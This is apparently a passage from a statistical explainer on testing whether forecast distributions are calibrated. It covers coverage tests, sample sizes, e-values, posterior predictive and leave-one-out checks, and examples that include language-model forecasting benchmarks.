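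The v values would have shown which kind of overconfidence produced these figures. A coverage of 79.1% for the 90% intervals could come from normal forecasts whose standard deviations are all too small by a factor of 1.31. Many of the misses, meaning outcomes outside the 90% intervals, would then have v between 0.9 and 0.99. The 99% intervals would cover 95% of outcomes, and widening every interval by 31% would solve the problem. The same coverage could also come from a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated on 88% of questions and wildly wrong on the other 12%. More than half of the misses would then have v very close to 1. The 99% intervals would cover 87% of outcomes, and no moderate widening would raise the coverage of the 90% intervals to 90%.

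The published scores suggest that many misses were far outside their intervals. GPT-5.4's average interval score was 7.32, calculated on logarithms of the quantities, with a penalty of 20 times the distance of each miss. If its upper ends were on average ten times its lower ends, which would be very wide for most of these questions, the width would account for 2.3 points of the score (assuming natural logarithms) and the misses for the other 5.0. Since 24.7% of the intervals missed, the average miss would then be outside the interval by a factor of about 2.8. On a lognormal forecast with an interval that wide, such an outcome has v = 0.998. If the intervals were narrower, the misses were even farther out. However, a few enormous misses could dominate the average, and only the individual v values would show whether they did.

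The evidence on newer models is not directly comparable. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max on numerical questions about the following day's events and reported a weighted interval score, which combines intervals at several levels. They take their system's lower scores as a sign of tighter intervals, but better central estimates would also lower the score, and coverage cannot be calculated from it. *CausalDS* (2026) reports coverage, but for estimates of causal effects from data rather than forecasts. GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 46% of the time. The paper classifies 72% of the misses as intervals that were reasonably well centred but too narrow.

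## How many outcomes are needed before a pattern means anything?

If a forecast is correct, v has a 2% chance of exceeding 0.98. That figure applies to a forecast the assessor chose before seeing the outcome. Among 20 independent and correct forecasts, the chance of at least one v above 0.98 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and among 100 it is 87%. If an assessor searches 20 forecasts for the most extreme outcome, the largest v must exceed 0.9974 to be as surprising as a 5% event.

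The same problem affects checks on many outcomes. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of outcomes, the size of the error, how many places the assessor looked for a pattern, and whether the outcomes are independent.

### Coverage at one level

If the forecasts are right and the outcomes are independent, the number of outcomes, out of n, that fall inside their central intervals at level λ has a binomial distribution with n trials and probability λ. The standard error of the observed coverage is √(λ(1 − λ)/n). At the 90% level, this is 9.5 percentage points with ten outcomes, 3 points with 100 and just under 1 point with 1,000.

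Suppose the true coverage is c, which is lower than λ. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects the forecasts when they are wrong. With a normal approximation to the binomial, the number of outcomes needed is

n = [(z₁√(λ(1 − λ)) + z₂√(c(1 − c))) / (λ − c)]²,

where z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power.

| True coverage of the 90% intervals | Outcomes needed |
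|---|---|
| 73% | about 25 |
| 80% | about 70 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 88% | about 1,500 |

A normal forecast achieves 73% coverage when the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the forecast one. So a couple of dozen outcomes can reveal a gross error, but detecting a mild one takes hundreds. The approximation is slightly optimistic for small samples. With 25 outcomes, an exact binomial test can reject only if there are six or more misses, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3.3% and a power of about 70%.

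The number of outcomes needed also depends on the level. At the 50% level, the assessor would need 64 outcomes to detect the same error in the standard deviation. A test that uses the size of every error needs fewer outcomes than one that counts hits. If the errors are normal, a test on the sum of the squared normal scores needs only about 18.

QuantSightBench tested language models on 1,000 numerical questions. The best coverage was 79.1%, more than eleven standard errors below 90% if the questions were independent. GPT-5.4 had 75.3% coverage and GPT-5.1 had 74.6%, a difference of seven questions. Chance could easily produce that difference unless the two models missed almost exactly the same questions.

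### Choosing the level afterwards

In the ten-outcome example, coverage was too low at all four levels checked earlier. The last row gives the binomial probability of a count at least that low if the forecasts are right.

| Level | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside, out of 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Probability | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

An assessor could fairly report a p-value of 0.03 after choosing the 80% level in advance, but not after calculating p-values at all four levels and reporting the lowest. Trying more levels makes the result look even stronger, because the intervals just below the 82% level also contain only five outcomes, and the probability of that is 0.02.

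Valentin gives the general calculation. With ten levels, each tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, if the tests were independent. They share the same outcomes, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, or equivalently multiplies the lowest p-value by that number. For the ten outcomes and four levels, the corrected p-value is 4 × 0.033 = 0.13.

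The Bonferroni correction also works for subgroups. Valentin recommends sorting forecasts into three to ten bins by predicted standard deviation and testing each bin, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. A single test requires about 250 outcomes to detect 85% coverage where the forecast implies 90%, but testing five bins requires about 400 outcomes in each, or 2,000 in total.

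### One test for all levels

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids the choice of level because it uses only the largest gap. For N independent uniform values, the probability of a gap larger than c is at most 2e^(−2Nc²). Setting this equal to α and solving for c gives the width of the band:

c = √(ln(2/α) / (2N)).

At α = 5%, c is 0.136 for N = 100 and 0.043 for N = 1,000. When applied to v, the test rejects if the coverage curve leaves the band of ±c around the diagonal at any level.

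For the ten outcomes, the largest gap in v is 0.32, just below v = 0.82, where coverage should be 82% but is 50%. The exact critical value at N = 10 is 0.41 (the formula gives 0.43, which is slightly too high for so small a sample), so the test does not reject, and the p-value is about 0.2. The largest gap in u is smaller, at 0.21. The failure to reject is weak evidence in the forecaster's favour, because with ten outcomes the test would usually miss even a standard deviation that is too small by a factor of 1.5.

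Whether to test u or v depends on the kind of error one wants to detect. If a forecast is wrong only in its width, the largest gap is twice as large for v as for u, because the departures in the two tails add up. If the forecast is biased, the gap is smaller for v than for u. The table shows how many outcomes are needed for the 5% band to shrink to the size of the true gap. At that point, the test has roughly an even chance or better of rejecting a normal forecast.

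| Error | Test on u | Test on v |
|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation 1.5 times the forecast one | 200 | 50 |
| True mean higher by 0.25 standard deviations | 190 | 8,000 |

Valentin prefers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to Bonferroni because it allows for the correlation between levels, and reports that it more often detects when the true standard deviation is 10% above the forecast one. But its band is equally wide at every level, although coverage varies less by chance near 0% and 100% than in the middle. With 100 outcomes and ten levels, Bonferroni rejects if 80 or fewer outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects only if 76 or fewer do. At the 50% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is slightly more sensitive, rejecting at 36 or fewer compared with 35 or fewer for Bonferroni. An assessor who cares mostly about the wide intervals may therefore do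 better to test a few levels fixed in advance.

*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses three other tests alongside the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to departures near 0 and 1. Pearson's chi-squared test compares the heights of the histogram's bars with their expected heights. The Doornik–Hansen test checks the skewness and kurtosis of the normal scores. Shifting or stretching all the scores together changes neither quantity, so the test can detect a wrong shape but would pass a normal forecast that is too low or too narrow.

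### Bands that follow the binomial spread

Säilynoja and colleagues construct a band that is narrow near the ends and wide in the middle. For a correct forecaster, the number of percentiles at or below any point z between 0 and 1 is binomial with N trials and probability z, so a central binomial interval at level 1 − γ gives limits for the curve at that point. If γ were 5%, a correct forecaster's curve would leave the band far more than 5% of the time, because it could do so at any point. Keeping the overall rate at 5% requires a smaller γ.

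One way to find γ is to simulate many sets of N uniform values, calculate the two-sided binomial tail probability at every point along each set's cumulative curve, and keep the smallest probability from each set. The next step is to choose γ so that only 5% of the simulated sets have a smallest probability below it. A faster method calculates, point by point, the probability that the whole curve stays inside the band, and adjusts γ until that probability is 95%. This works because, once we know how many values lie below one point, the number below the next does not depend on the earlier part of the curve. For 250 values, the faster method took 0.6 seconds on a 2015 laptop, compared with 10 seconds for the simulation.

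They also show how a histogram can mislead. They drew two histograms of the same 250 uniform values, one with 20 bins and one with 50, and marked a 95% interval for the height of each bar. All the bars were within their intervals in the first histogram but not in the second. With 50 bins, about two or three bars should fall outside by chance. The curve for the same values stayed inside its band.

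In simulations with 100 values, the band detected most kinds of departure about as often as the tests earlier research had recommended for each kind. It was weaker when the percentiles clustered around 0.5, as they do when forecasts are too wide. The method works equally well for v, where it gives a band for the coverage curve.

### When outcomes share a shock

So far the outcomes have been independent. Suppose instead that a forecaster predicts inflation in ten countries and that a change in oil prices can push all ten outcomes the same way. If the errors have equal variances and a correlation of ρ between each pair, n forecasts give as much information about the average bias as

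n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8. Adding countries hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

Correlation between errors reduces the effective sample size less when checking the width of the forecasts than when checking their center. If the errors are jointly normal and each pair has correlation ρ = 0.5, their squares have correlation ρ² = 0.25, so ten forecasts give about as much information about the average squared error as 3.1 independent ones.

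An assessor who ignores the correlation between countries' errors can mistake an ordinary result for a very unlikely one. The probability that all ten outcomes land above their medians is 1 in 1,024 if the errors are independent, but 1 in 11 if they have a correlation of 0.5. The second figure holds when each country's error is its own shock minus a common shock, with all eleven shocks independent and identically distributed. All ten errors are then positive exactly when the common shock is the lowest of the eleven, and each shock is equally likely to be the lowest.

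### When forecasts overlap in time

A forecaster who makes a twelve-month inflation forecast every month produces 120 forecasts in ten years, and each shares eleven months with the next. If the monthly surprises are independent and equally large, the 120 forecasts provide about as much information about average bias as ten independent ones.

Forecasts of the next observation are easier to test because the forecaster knows the previous outcome when issuing a new forecast and can correct for any pattern in the errors. The tests in Bröcker (2022), *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, rely on this. They add up the deviations between forecasts and outcomes in order of the forecast value and use the largest running total. If the forecasts are right given everything that has happened so far, that total has the same large-sample distribution whatever the forecasts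 are about. This result does not hold at longer lead times, when the forecaster issues new forecasts before the outcomes of earlier ones are known.

*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) points out that percentiles can be dependent even when each forecast is only for the next observation and is right when judged separately. Valentin assumes this dependence is weak enough to ignore for a year of daily temperature forecasts. The correlation plots that Diebold and colleagues recommended would test that assumption. If the correlation between percentiles were 0.3 from one day to the next and shrank geometrically over longer gaps, the average of the 365 percentiles would be only as precise as the average of about 200 independent ones.

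A simple remedy for overlap is to test only every twelfth monthly forecast. This leaves twelve possible starting months, and the assessor should not try them all and report only the most striking result. Dependence can also make standard tests reject too rarely. Tesso and Vehtari found that this happens when a model forecasts each outcome from all the others.

### Checking while the outcomes arrive

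The tests described so far require the assessor to decide in advance when to stop collecting outcomes, but many forecasters check their record every day or month. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that someone who tests daily at the 5% level will almost certainly see false alarms within a year. This is true if each test uses new data. If each test repeats the calculation on a growing record, false alarms accumulate more slowly because consecutive tests share most of their data, but one will still occur eventually.

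An *e-value* allows checking at any time. It is a non-negative number, calculated from the outcomes, whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are right. One can think of it as the payoff from a fair bet of one unit against the forecaster. Suppose the assessor bets that the 90% intervals really cover only 75% of outcomes. Each hit then multiplies the money by 0.75/0.90 = 0.83, and each miss multiplies it by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. If the true coverage is 90%, the average multiplier is

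0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1,

so the assessor has no expected gain. A result called Ville's inequality says that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α times the original stake is then at most α, however long the betting continues. The assessor can therefore reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches 20.

Four misses at the start would bring the money to 2.5⁴, or about 39, which is above the threshold of 20. The seven hits and three misses in the earlier example bring it to 4.4. If the true coverage is 73%, the money typically grows by 12% per outcome and reaches 20 after about 26 outcomes. But if it is 85%, the money typically shrinks by about 2% per outcome, because the bet assumes a larger error than the real one. A bet on 85% coverage would reach 20, but only after about 245 outcomes.

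Arnold and colleagues learn the bet from past outcomes, so they don't have to guess the error. They fit a flexible curve to the percentiles seen so far and use its height at the next percentile as the next multiplier. One version uses beta distributions, whose curves can be sloped, humped or U-shaped. In simulations with 360 outcomes, this version detected errors in width more often than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but bias less often. In that comparison, the assessor could stop as soon as the money reached 20. An assessor who looked only at the final amount would have detected fewer errors than with a classical test.

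They applied a version with a more flexible curve to weather forecasts at 22 German stations from 2009 to early 2014. At Schwerin, the histogram for forecasts of the next day's wind gusts looked nearly flat, but the accumulated e-value had passed ten million by the end of 2011. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction after 2011, so the two periods cancelled out in the histogram. Bets based on the earlier outcomes then lost, and the e-value fell almost to zero by the end. The rejection in 2011 still stands because Ville's inequality covers the highest value reached. Selection cannot explain it either, since multiplying the p-value of one in ten million by all 198 combinations of 22 stations, three weather variables and three lead times gives only 0.00002.

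Overlapping forecasts need a different calculation. If the lead time is h steps, Arnold and colleagues split the forecasts into h interleaved series, multiply the e-values within each series and average the results. Ville's inequality does not apply to this average, so for a valid test they average the highest value each series has reached and multiply the threshold by e ln h, where e is about 2.718. For forecasts twelve months ahead, this raises the 5% threshold from 20 to 135.

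Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used this approach for forecasts of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland one to twelve months ahead. Simple models, such as one that predicts no change, were generally well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which model many economic series together, tended to be overconfident. The evidence against them built up mainly during the global financial crisis in the United States and during the rise in inflation after the pandemic in the euro area. A single test over the whole period would not show when the forecasts failed. Hundreds of monthly outcomes may also contain only one or two such crises, and so give little evidence about how a model will behave in the next one.

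Farran's monitor tests for a change in calibration. It ranks each new percentile among all the earlier ones, and these ranks are uniform as long as the percentiles keep the same distribution, whatever its shape. So a forecaster who is overconfident to the same degree every day triggers no more alarms than a perfectly calibrated one. The signal also fades after a change, as percentiles from the new period accumulate in the record.

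A monitor protected against false alarms can still miss an error. Valentin monitored a simulated robot whose tracking software ignored a steady drift in its movement, with 20 runs of 500 steps at each of three drift speeds. The monitor raised an alarm in none of the runs at half the baseline drift, three at the baseline and nine at double the baseline. Valentin considers this the behaviour that a safety case needs, but even at the highest speed the monitor missed the fault in more than half the runs. The drift may have reduced coverage too little to be detected in 500 steps.

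### When there are too many outcomes

With enough data, a test will reject almost any forecaster, because no real forecast distribution is exactly right. Valentin considers a true standard deviation that exceeds the forecast one by a small fraction ε. The standardised test statistic for n outcomes is then about ε√(2n). For ε = 0.03, it reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 at about 2,100 outcomes, although an error that small lowers the coverage of 90% intervals only to 89%.

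One response is to reject only errors that matter. The one-sided test does this by ignoring intervals that are too wide. Testing in one direction also narrows the band slightly, from 13.6 to 12.2 points with 100 outcomes. For the ten outcomes, the critical value falls from 0.41 to 0.37, still above the observed 0.32. But the assessor has to choose the direction before seeing the data, and a forecaster can always pass by issuing extremely wide distributions.

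Valentin also proposes a *tolerance band*, which allows a shortfall of, say, 2 percentage points. If ĉ(λ) is the observed coverage at level λ and t is the tolerance, the forecasts pass if

ĉ(λ) ≥ λ − √(ln(1/α) / (2N)) − t at every level λ.

As N grows, the square root shrinks towards zero but the tolerance remains, so a forecaster whose true shortfall is below 2 points keeps passing.

Valentin describes this as a one-sided equivalence test, but in an equivalence test the null hypothesis is that the error exceeds the tolerance, and a forecaster passes only if there is enough evidence to reject it. Valentin's rule instead takes acceptable error as the null hypothesis, which makes it easier to pass with less data. With ten outcomes and a tolerance of 2 points, a forecaster could pass even if only five outcomes fell inside the 90% intervals.

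Suppose a forecaster issues 90% intervals, and the largest acceptable shortfall in coverage is 5 percentage points. To show that the intervals are good enough, the assessor should test the hypothesis that their true coverage is 85% or less, and approve the forecasts only if the data reject it. If the intervals really cover 90% of outcomes, the forecaster would need about 280 outcomes for an 80% chance of approval.

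## What changes when the outcome helped to fit the model?

The forecasters in the earlier examples fixed each distribution before anyone saw the outcome. Analysts often check a model by instead fitting it to a set of observations and then finding each observation's percentile on the fitted model's predictive distribution. The calculation is the same, but fitting has moved the distribution towards each observation, so its percentile tends to be closer to 0.5 than a new outcome's would be. The theorem that percentiles are uniform no longer applies, because the observation is not an independent draw from the distribution.

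It matters whether the outcome influenced the distribution, not when the outcome occurred. A model fitted in March can properly forecast a January figure that the analyst has never used. But an analyst who tries ten models and keeps the one that best matches last year's outcomes has used those outcomes, even if none of them entered the final fit.

### Five weighings

Suppose someone weighs an object five times on a scale whose errors are normal with a known standard deviation of 1 gram. The readings are 99.1, 99.8, 100.0, 100.5 and 102.6 grams, and their average is 100.4. We use a flat prior, which treats every true weight as equally plausible beforehand. The posterior distribution for the true weight is then normal, centred on 100.4, with variance 1/5. The predictive distribution for another reading has the same centre, but its variance is 1 + 1/5.

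The highest reading is 2.2 grams above the average, or 2.01 predictive standard deviations, which gives u = 0.978 and v = 0.955. If the analyst leaves that reading out and fits the model to the other four, the centre drops to 99.85 and the predictive variance becomes 1 + 1/4. The reading is then 2.46 standard deviations above the centre, so v rises to 0.986 and the two-sided tail probability falls from 4.5% to 1.4%.

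The same thing happens on average when the model is right. With n readings, the difference between one reading and the average of all n has variance 1 − 1/n, because the reading makes up part of the average. The predictive variance is 1 + 1/n. The standardised residual therefore has variance

(1 − 1/n) / (1 + 1/n) = (n − 1)/(n + 1),

while the standardised error of a new reading has variance 1. For n = 5 the residual's variance is 2/3 and its standard deviation 0.816, so the central 90% interval contains a fitted reading with probability 2Φ(1.645/0.816) − 1, or 95.6%.

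| Level of central interval | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a new reading | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Contains a fitted reading | 59.1% | 88.3% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 99.8% |

The values of v shift towards 0 and average 0.44 instead of 0.5, so a correct model looks too wide. An overconfident model can look correct. If the scale's errors really have a standard deviation of 1.22 grams, the standardised residuals have variance 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 and the percentiles of the fitted readings are exactly uniform. The 90% intervals then contain 90% of the fitted readings but only 82% of new ones.

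Leaving each reading out of its own forecast removes the distortion. The difference between a reading and the average of the other n − 1 has variance 1 + 1/(n − 1), which is also the predictive variance, so each percentile is exactly uniform when the model is right.

The problem fades with more readings of the same object. The 90% interval contains 91.6% of fitted readings when n is 20, and 90.3% when n is 100. But more data does not help if the model gains parameters just as fast. With 50 unrelated objects, each weighed five times, the interval still contains 95.6% of the 250 fitted readings.

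### The posterior predictive p-value

The percentile of a fitted observation is a special case of a *posterior predictive p-value*. The analyst chooses a statistic T, a number calculated from the whole dataset, such as its largest value. The next step is to draw parameter values θ from the posterior distribution, simulate from each a replicated dataset y_rep of the same size as the real one, and count how often T is at least as large as it was in the real data y:

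p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y).

If T picks out observation i, p is the predictive probability of a value at or above yᵢ, which is 1 − u for a continuous distribution.

Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, gave the check its formal definition. Meng (1994), in *Posterior Predictive P-Values*, allowed T to depend on the unknown parameters as well as the data. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, applied this to the fit of whole models, and pointed out that p is the classical p-value averaged over the posterior distribution:

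p = ∫ P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | θ) π(θ | y) dθ.

The motivating case was a brain scan with 22,464 detector counts. The standard chi-squared measure of misfit was about 30,000, which clearly ruled out the model, as would any value above about 23,000. A value of 22,000 would have been hard to judge, because a classical test subtracts the number of fitted parameters from the number of data points, and nobody knew how many parameters a continuous, non-negative image should count as. Simulating from the posterior gives a reference distribution for the misfit without requiring that number.

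The result depends heavily on which T is used. In 1882, Simon Newcomb made 66 measurements of the speed of light, two of which were far below the rest. A normal model fails the check badly if T is the smallest measurement. In the weighing example, if T is the average reading, the replicated averages are centred on the observed one, and p is 0.5 whatever the readings were.

### Is a p-value stuck near 0.5 a fault?

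In *P Values for Composite Null Models*, Bayarri and Berger (2000) proposed two replacements for the posterior predictive p-value. One, the partial posterior predictive p-value, fits the model only to the information in the data that T does not contain. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura proved that both replacements are uniform in large samples. They also showed that if the typical value of T depends on the parameters, the posterior predictive p-value is *conservative*, meaning it clusters around ½ and rejects a correct model less often than its nominal rate.

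They found that plugging in an estimate of the parameters is also conservative, but less so. The same order holds for the weighings, where the plug-in 90% interval contains 93.4% of fitted readings and the posterior predictive interval contains 95.6%. But the plug-in interval contains only 86.7% of new readings, so this result is not a reason to prefer plugging in.

Critics usually blame the "double use" of the data, once to fit the model and once to test it. Gelman (2010) replied that a posterior predictive check conditions on the data exactly once, like any Bayesian calculation. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland answered, in emails that Gelman published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), that y plainly appears twice in the formula, on both sides of the conditioning bar. Commentators on Bayarri and Berger's paper also disagreed about what counts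 as double use. The paper's *Rejoinder* (2000) reports that Michael Evans thought only splitting the data into independent parts avoids it, while Hal Stern took the opposite view.

The reading of 102.6 grams has a posterior predictive p-value of 0.022. If the model is right, that is the correct probability that the next reading will be higher. But each of the five fitted readings had only a 0.7% chance of getting a p-value this low. Gelman is interested in the first probability and the critics in the second.

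Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, argues that a p-value near 0.5 can be either right or useless, depending on the purpose. In the first example, a single observation y is normal with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The observation is 500, about five standard deviations from the prior mean. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, and y would have to exceed 28,000 to bring it to 0.025. A p-value rescaled to be uniform under the prior and the model, which Gelman calls a *u-value*, is 3 × 10⁻⁷. Gelman prefers 0.486. The posterior for θ is normal with mean 499.95 and standard deviation 1. Changing the prior standard deviation to 50 or 5,000 would hardly affect this posterior but would change the u-value enormously, even though the inference is fine in every case.

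Greenland found this unconvincing. A value of 500 would make him suspect that someone had misrecorded the data by orders of magnitude, and he would want a check to warn him before he combined the data with the prior. He suggested always reporting a prior or recalibrated check next to the posterior one. Gelman replied that a model can predict well for the groups it has data on and badly for new groups, and that the two uses need different checks.

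The second example shows a weakness of the posterior predictive check. A normal model is fitted to a dataset of 1,000 points, of which 990 are missing, and T is the skewness of the complete dataset. The analyst simulates the missing values from the fitted model, then compares the completed dataset with replicated ones. Since the model generates 99% of the completed dataset and all of each replicated one, the p-value stays near 0.5 even if the ten real observations are badly skewed. The check would work if T were the skewness of those ten alone. Gelman therefore advises against statistics that depend heavily on imputed data.

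Gelman's defence of the first example is reasonable for someone who only wants to estimate θ, but it doesn't apply to checking whether predictive distributions have the right width. The model that understated the scale's errors passed the check on the readings used to fit it, yet its intervals would miss 18% of new readings instead of 10%.

### Recalibrating by simulation

Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, rescale the posterior predictive p-value. Their *calibrated* p-value is the probability of a posterior predictive p-value at least as low as the observed one when the data come from the prior and the model, so it is uniform by construction. They note that a raw value of 0.28 can be extremely surprising in one problem, while 0.06 is unremarkable in another. In Newcomb's data, a measure of asymmetry in the middle of the distribution has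 a raw p-value of 0.208. A textbook analysis concluded from a similar figure that chance could explain the asymmetry, but Hjort and colleagues object that this cannot be judged until the p-value is on a proper scale.

The calculation needs two layers of simulation. The analyst draws B parameter values from the prior, simulates a dataset from each, fits the model to each dataset, and calculates each p-value from A posterior draws. If A and B are both 1,000, this takes 1,000 extra model fits and a million replicated datasets. The answer also depends on the prior, even when there is enough data to make the posterior insensitive to it. The method doesn't work with a completely flat prior, because one cannot draw parameter values from it.

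A uniform p-value may not help detect a wrong model. In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024) consider a normal model with known variance, fitted to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. With the sample mean as T, the raw p-value tends to 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy. They conclude that recalibrating it gives a uniform value in both cases, so the check cannot distinguish them. Their derivation treats the raw value as exactly 0.5 apart from simulation noise. An exact calculation of the version from Hjort and colleagues would compare the sample mean with the prior, and could flag Cauchy data if the prior were narrow.

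Their regression experiment is more persuasive. It has 50 observations and 100 coefficients, so a prior that barely restrains the coefficients leads to severe overfitting. A check on data kept out of the fit detected this, but the posterior predictive check and two recalibrated versions of it did not.

### Keeping some of the data back

That check is the *holdout predictive check*. The analyst fits the model to one part of the data and compares T for the other part with its distribution in replicated datasets. Moran and colleagues prove that the p-value is uniform in large samples if the model is right and T is approximately normal. In the Cauchy example, the probability that the check rejects the normal model approaches 1 as the dataset grows. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that a posterior predictive check using the maximum instead of the mean would also have found the problem. But with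 held-out data, the analyst doesn't need to know in advance which statistics are safe.

Splitting the data leaves less data to fit the model and fewer outcomes to test it, and the result depends on the split. It also rules out statistics that require all the observations together.

Percentiles of held-out observations are each uniform, but they are not independent because they share the error in the fitted parameters. If the analyst fits the weighing model to 50 readings and holds out another 50, an estimate that is slightly too high lowers all 50 held-out percentiles. The standardised errors have a small pairwise correlation, 1/51, but the 50 percentiles provide only about as much information about bias as 25 independent ones. The holdout p-value allows for this because it uses a single parameter draw for all the observations in each replicated dataset.

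Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently developed the same method and found a limit to its power. If the model can match the average value of T, the probability of rejection may level off below 1 however much data there is. With the mean as T, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a normal model whose standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.5 only 19% of the time in large samples. It almost never rejects a model whose standard deviation is much too large. Their *divided* check combines p-values from several splits, and its power approaches 1 as the dataset grows. It works better than the single split for large datasets or subtle faults, but worse for small datasets or gross faults.

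A *sequential check* forecasts each observation from the earlier ones, as in Dawid's prequential approach. In the weighing model, the resulting percentiles are exactly uniform and independent, so the standard tests apply without adjustment. But the early forecasts use very little data, and five readings produce only four percentiles because a flat prior gives no forecast for the first. For data with no natural order, such as patients in a trial, the result also depends on the order the analyst chooses.

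### Leaving out one observation at a time

*Leave-one-out* checking fits the model to all the observations except one, finds that observation's percentile in the forecast, and repeats this for every observation. Each forecast uses nearly all the data. Refitting the model for every observation can be slow, so software usually fits it once to all the data and reweights the posterior draws. It gives less weight to draws that make the omitted observation more likely, which approximates the posterior without that observation. The approximation can fail if the observation had a strong influence on the fit.

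Each leave-one-out percentile is uniform, exactly in the weighing model and approximately in many others, but the percentiles are not independent. Tesso and Vehtari attribute the dependence to the overlap in the data used to make the forecasts. The shared error in the parameters would by itself make the percentiles rise and fall together, as it does for held-out readings. But each reading also helps to forecast all the others, so a high reading raises their forecasts and lowers their percentiles. In the weighing model this second effect is stronger, and any two standardised errors have a correlation of −1/(n − 1). The errors add up to zero, so any four of the five determine the last.

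This makes the cumulative curve of the percentiles vary less than the standard bands allow. The number of percentiles at or below 0.5 has a standard deviation of 5 for 100 independent percentiles, but 3.0 for 100 leave-one-out percentiles from the weighing model. A binomial test that rejects if this number is 39 or fewer, or 61 or more, has a false-alarm rate of 3.5% in the first case and about 0.05% in the second. The test also misses faulty models because its band is too wide for leave-one-out percentiles.

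Tesso and Vehtari write that the dependence becomes negligible once the data are plentiful relative to the model's effective number of parameters. This is true of any one pair of percentiles but not of the whole curve, because the number of pairs grows as fast as their correlations shrink. In the weighing model, the standard deviation at the median is about 40% too small however many readings there are.

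### Tests that allow for the dependence

The tests that Tesso and Vehtari propose give each percentile, or each position in the sorted list, its own p-value pᵢ, and combine them through

C = (1/n) Σ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π).

If pᵢ is uniform, each term in the sum has a standard Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that a large average nearly always comes from a few very large terms, whether or not the terms are correlated. The overall p-value is therefore approximately the probability that a standard Cauchy variable exceeds C, at least when that probability is small.

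Their default test, POT-C, compares the i-th smallest percentile with the beta distribution that the i-th smallest of n uniform values would follow. Another test, PIET-C, converts each percentile uᵢ to a quantile of a chosen distribution and calculates that quantile's two-sided p-value. The chosen distribution cancels out, so the p-value is pᵢ = 2 min(uᵢ, 1 − uᵢ). This equals 1 − v, so PIET-C tests the two-sided values.

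For the five weighings, the leave-one-out values of v are 0.85, 0.50, 0.35, 0.09 and 0.986. Their terms in the sum are 2.0, 0.0, −0.5, −3.5 and 22.9, so C is 4.2 and the overall p-value is 0.07. C is large mainly because of the reading of 102.6 grams, whose term is partly offset by that of the reading nearest the centre. Tesso and Vehtari find that dropping terms with pᵢ above 0.5 slightly improves the power.

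They compared these tests with two that use posterior draws directly. The *sampled posterior p-value* calculates all the percentiles from a single random draw of the parameters. In the weighing model this makes them exactly uniform and independent without leaving out any data, but the result depends on the draw. For the reading of 102.6 grams, v would usually fall between 0.81 and 0.998. The *uniform parametrization check* of Covington and Miller (2025) reduces this randomness by combining the test results from many draws.

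In the main test of false alarms, Tesso and Vehtari simulated 5,000 datasets for each of six settings and fitted a model that could describe the data well. Each dataset had 50 groups, and the model combined a separate level for each group with a flexible curve. For three of the settings, the table gives the percentage of datasets in which a test at the 5% level rejected the model.

| Test | 500 observations, very flexible curve | 250 observations, moderately flexible curve | 750 observations, moderately flexible curve |
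|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Anderson–Darling | 0.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| POT-C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| PIET-C | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Sampled posterior p-value | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Uniform parametrization check (with Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 6.6 | 6.3 | 8.8 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test hardly ever rejected, even with 750 observations. PIET-C's rejection rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.2% in all six settings. POT-C was almost as conservative as the older tests when the model was flexible relative to the data.

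The gain in power depends on how the model is wrong. Tesso and Vehtari fitted a normal model to non-normal data in 50 groups of five observations. When the data had heavy tails, PIET-C detected the problem much more often than the other methods, and POT-C also clearly outperformed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling tests. When the data had lighter tails than the model, the power of the new tests fell to zero. PIET-C fails here because outcomes that are too central give values of v near 0, which make C negative. The test rejects only when C is large and positive, so it can detect overconfidence but not underconfidence.

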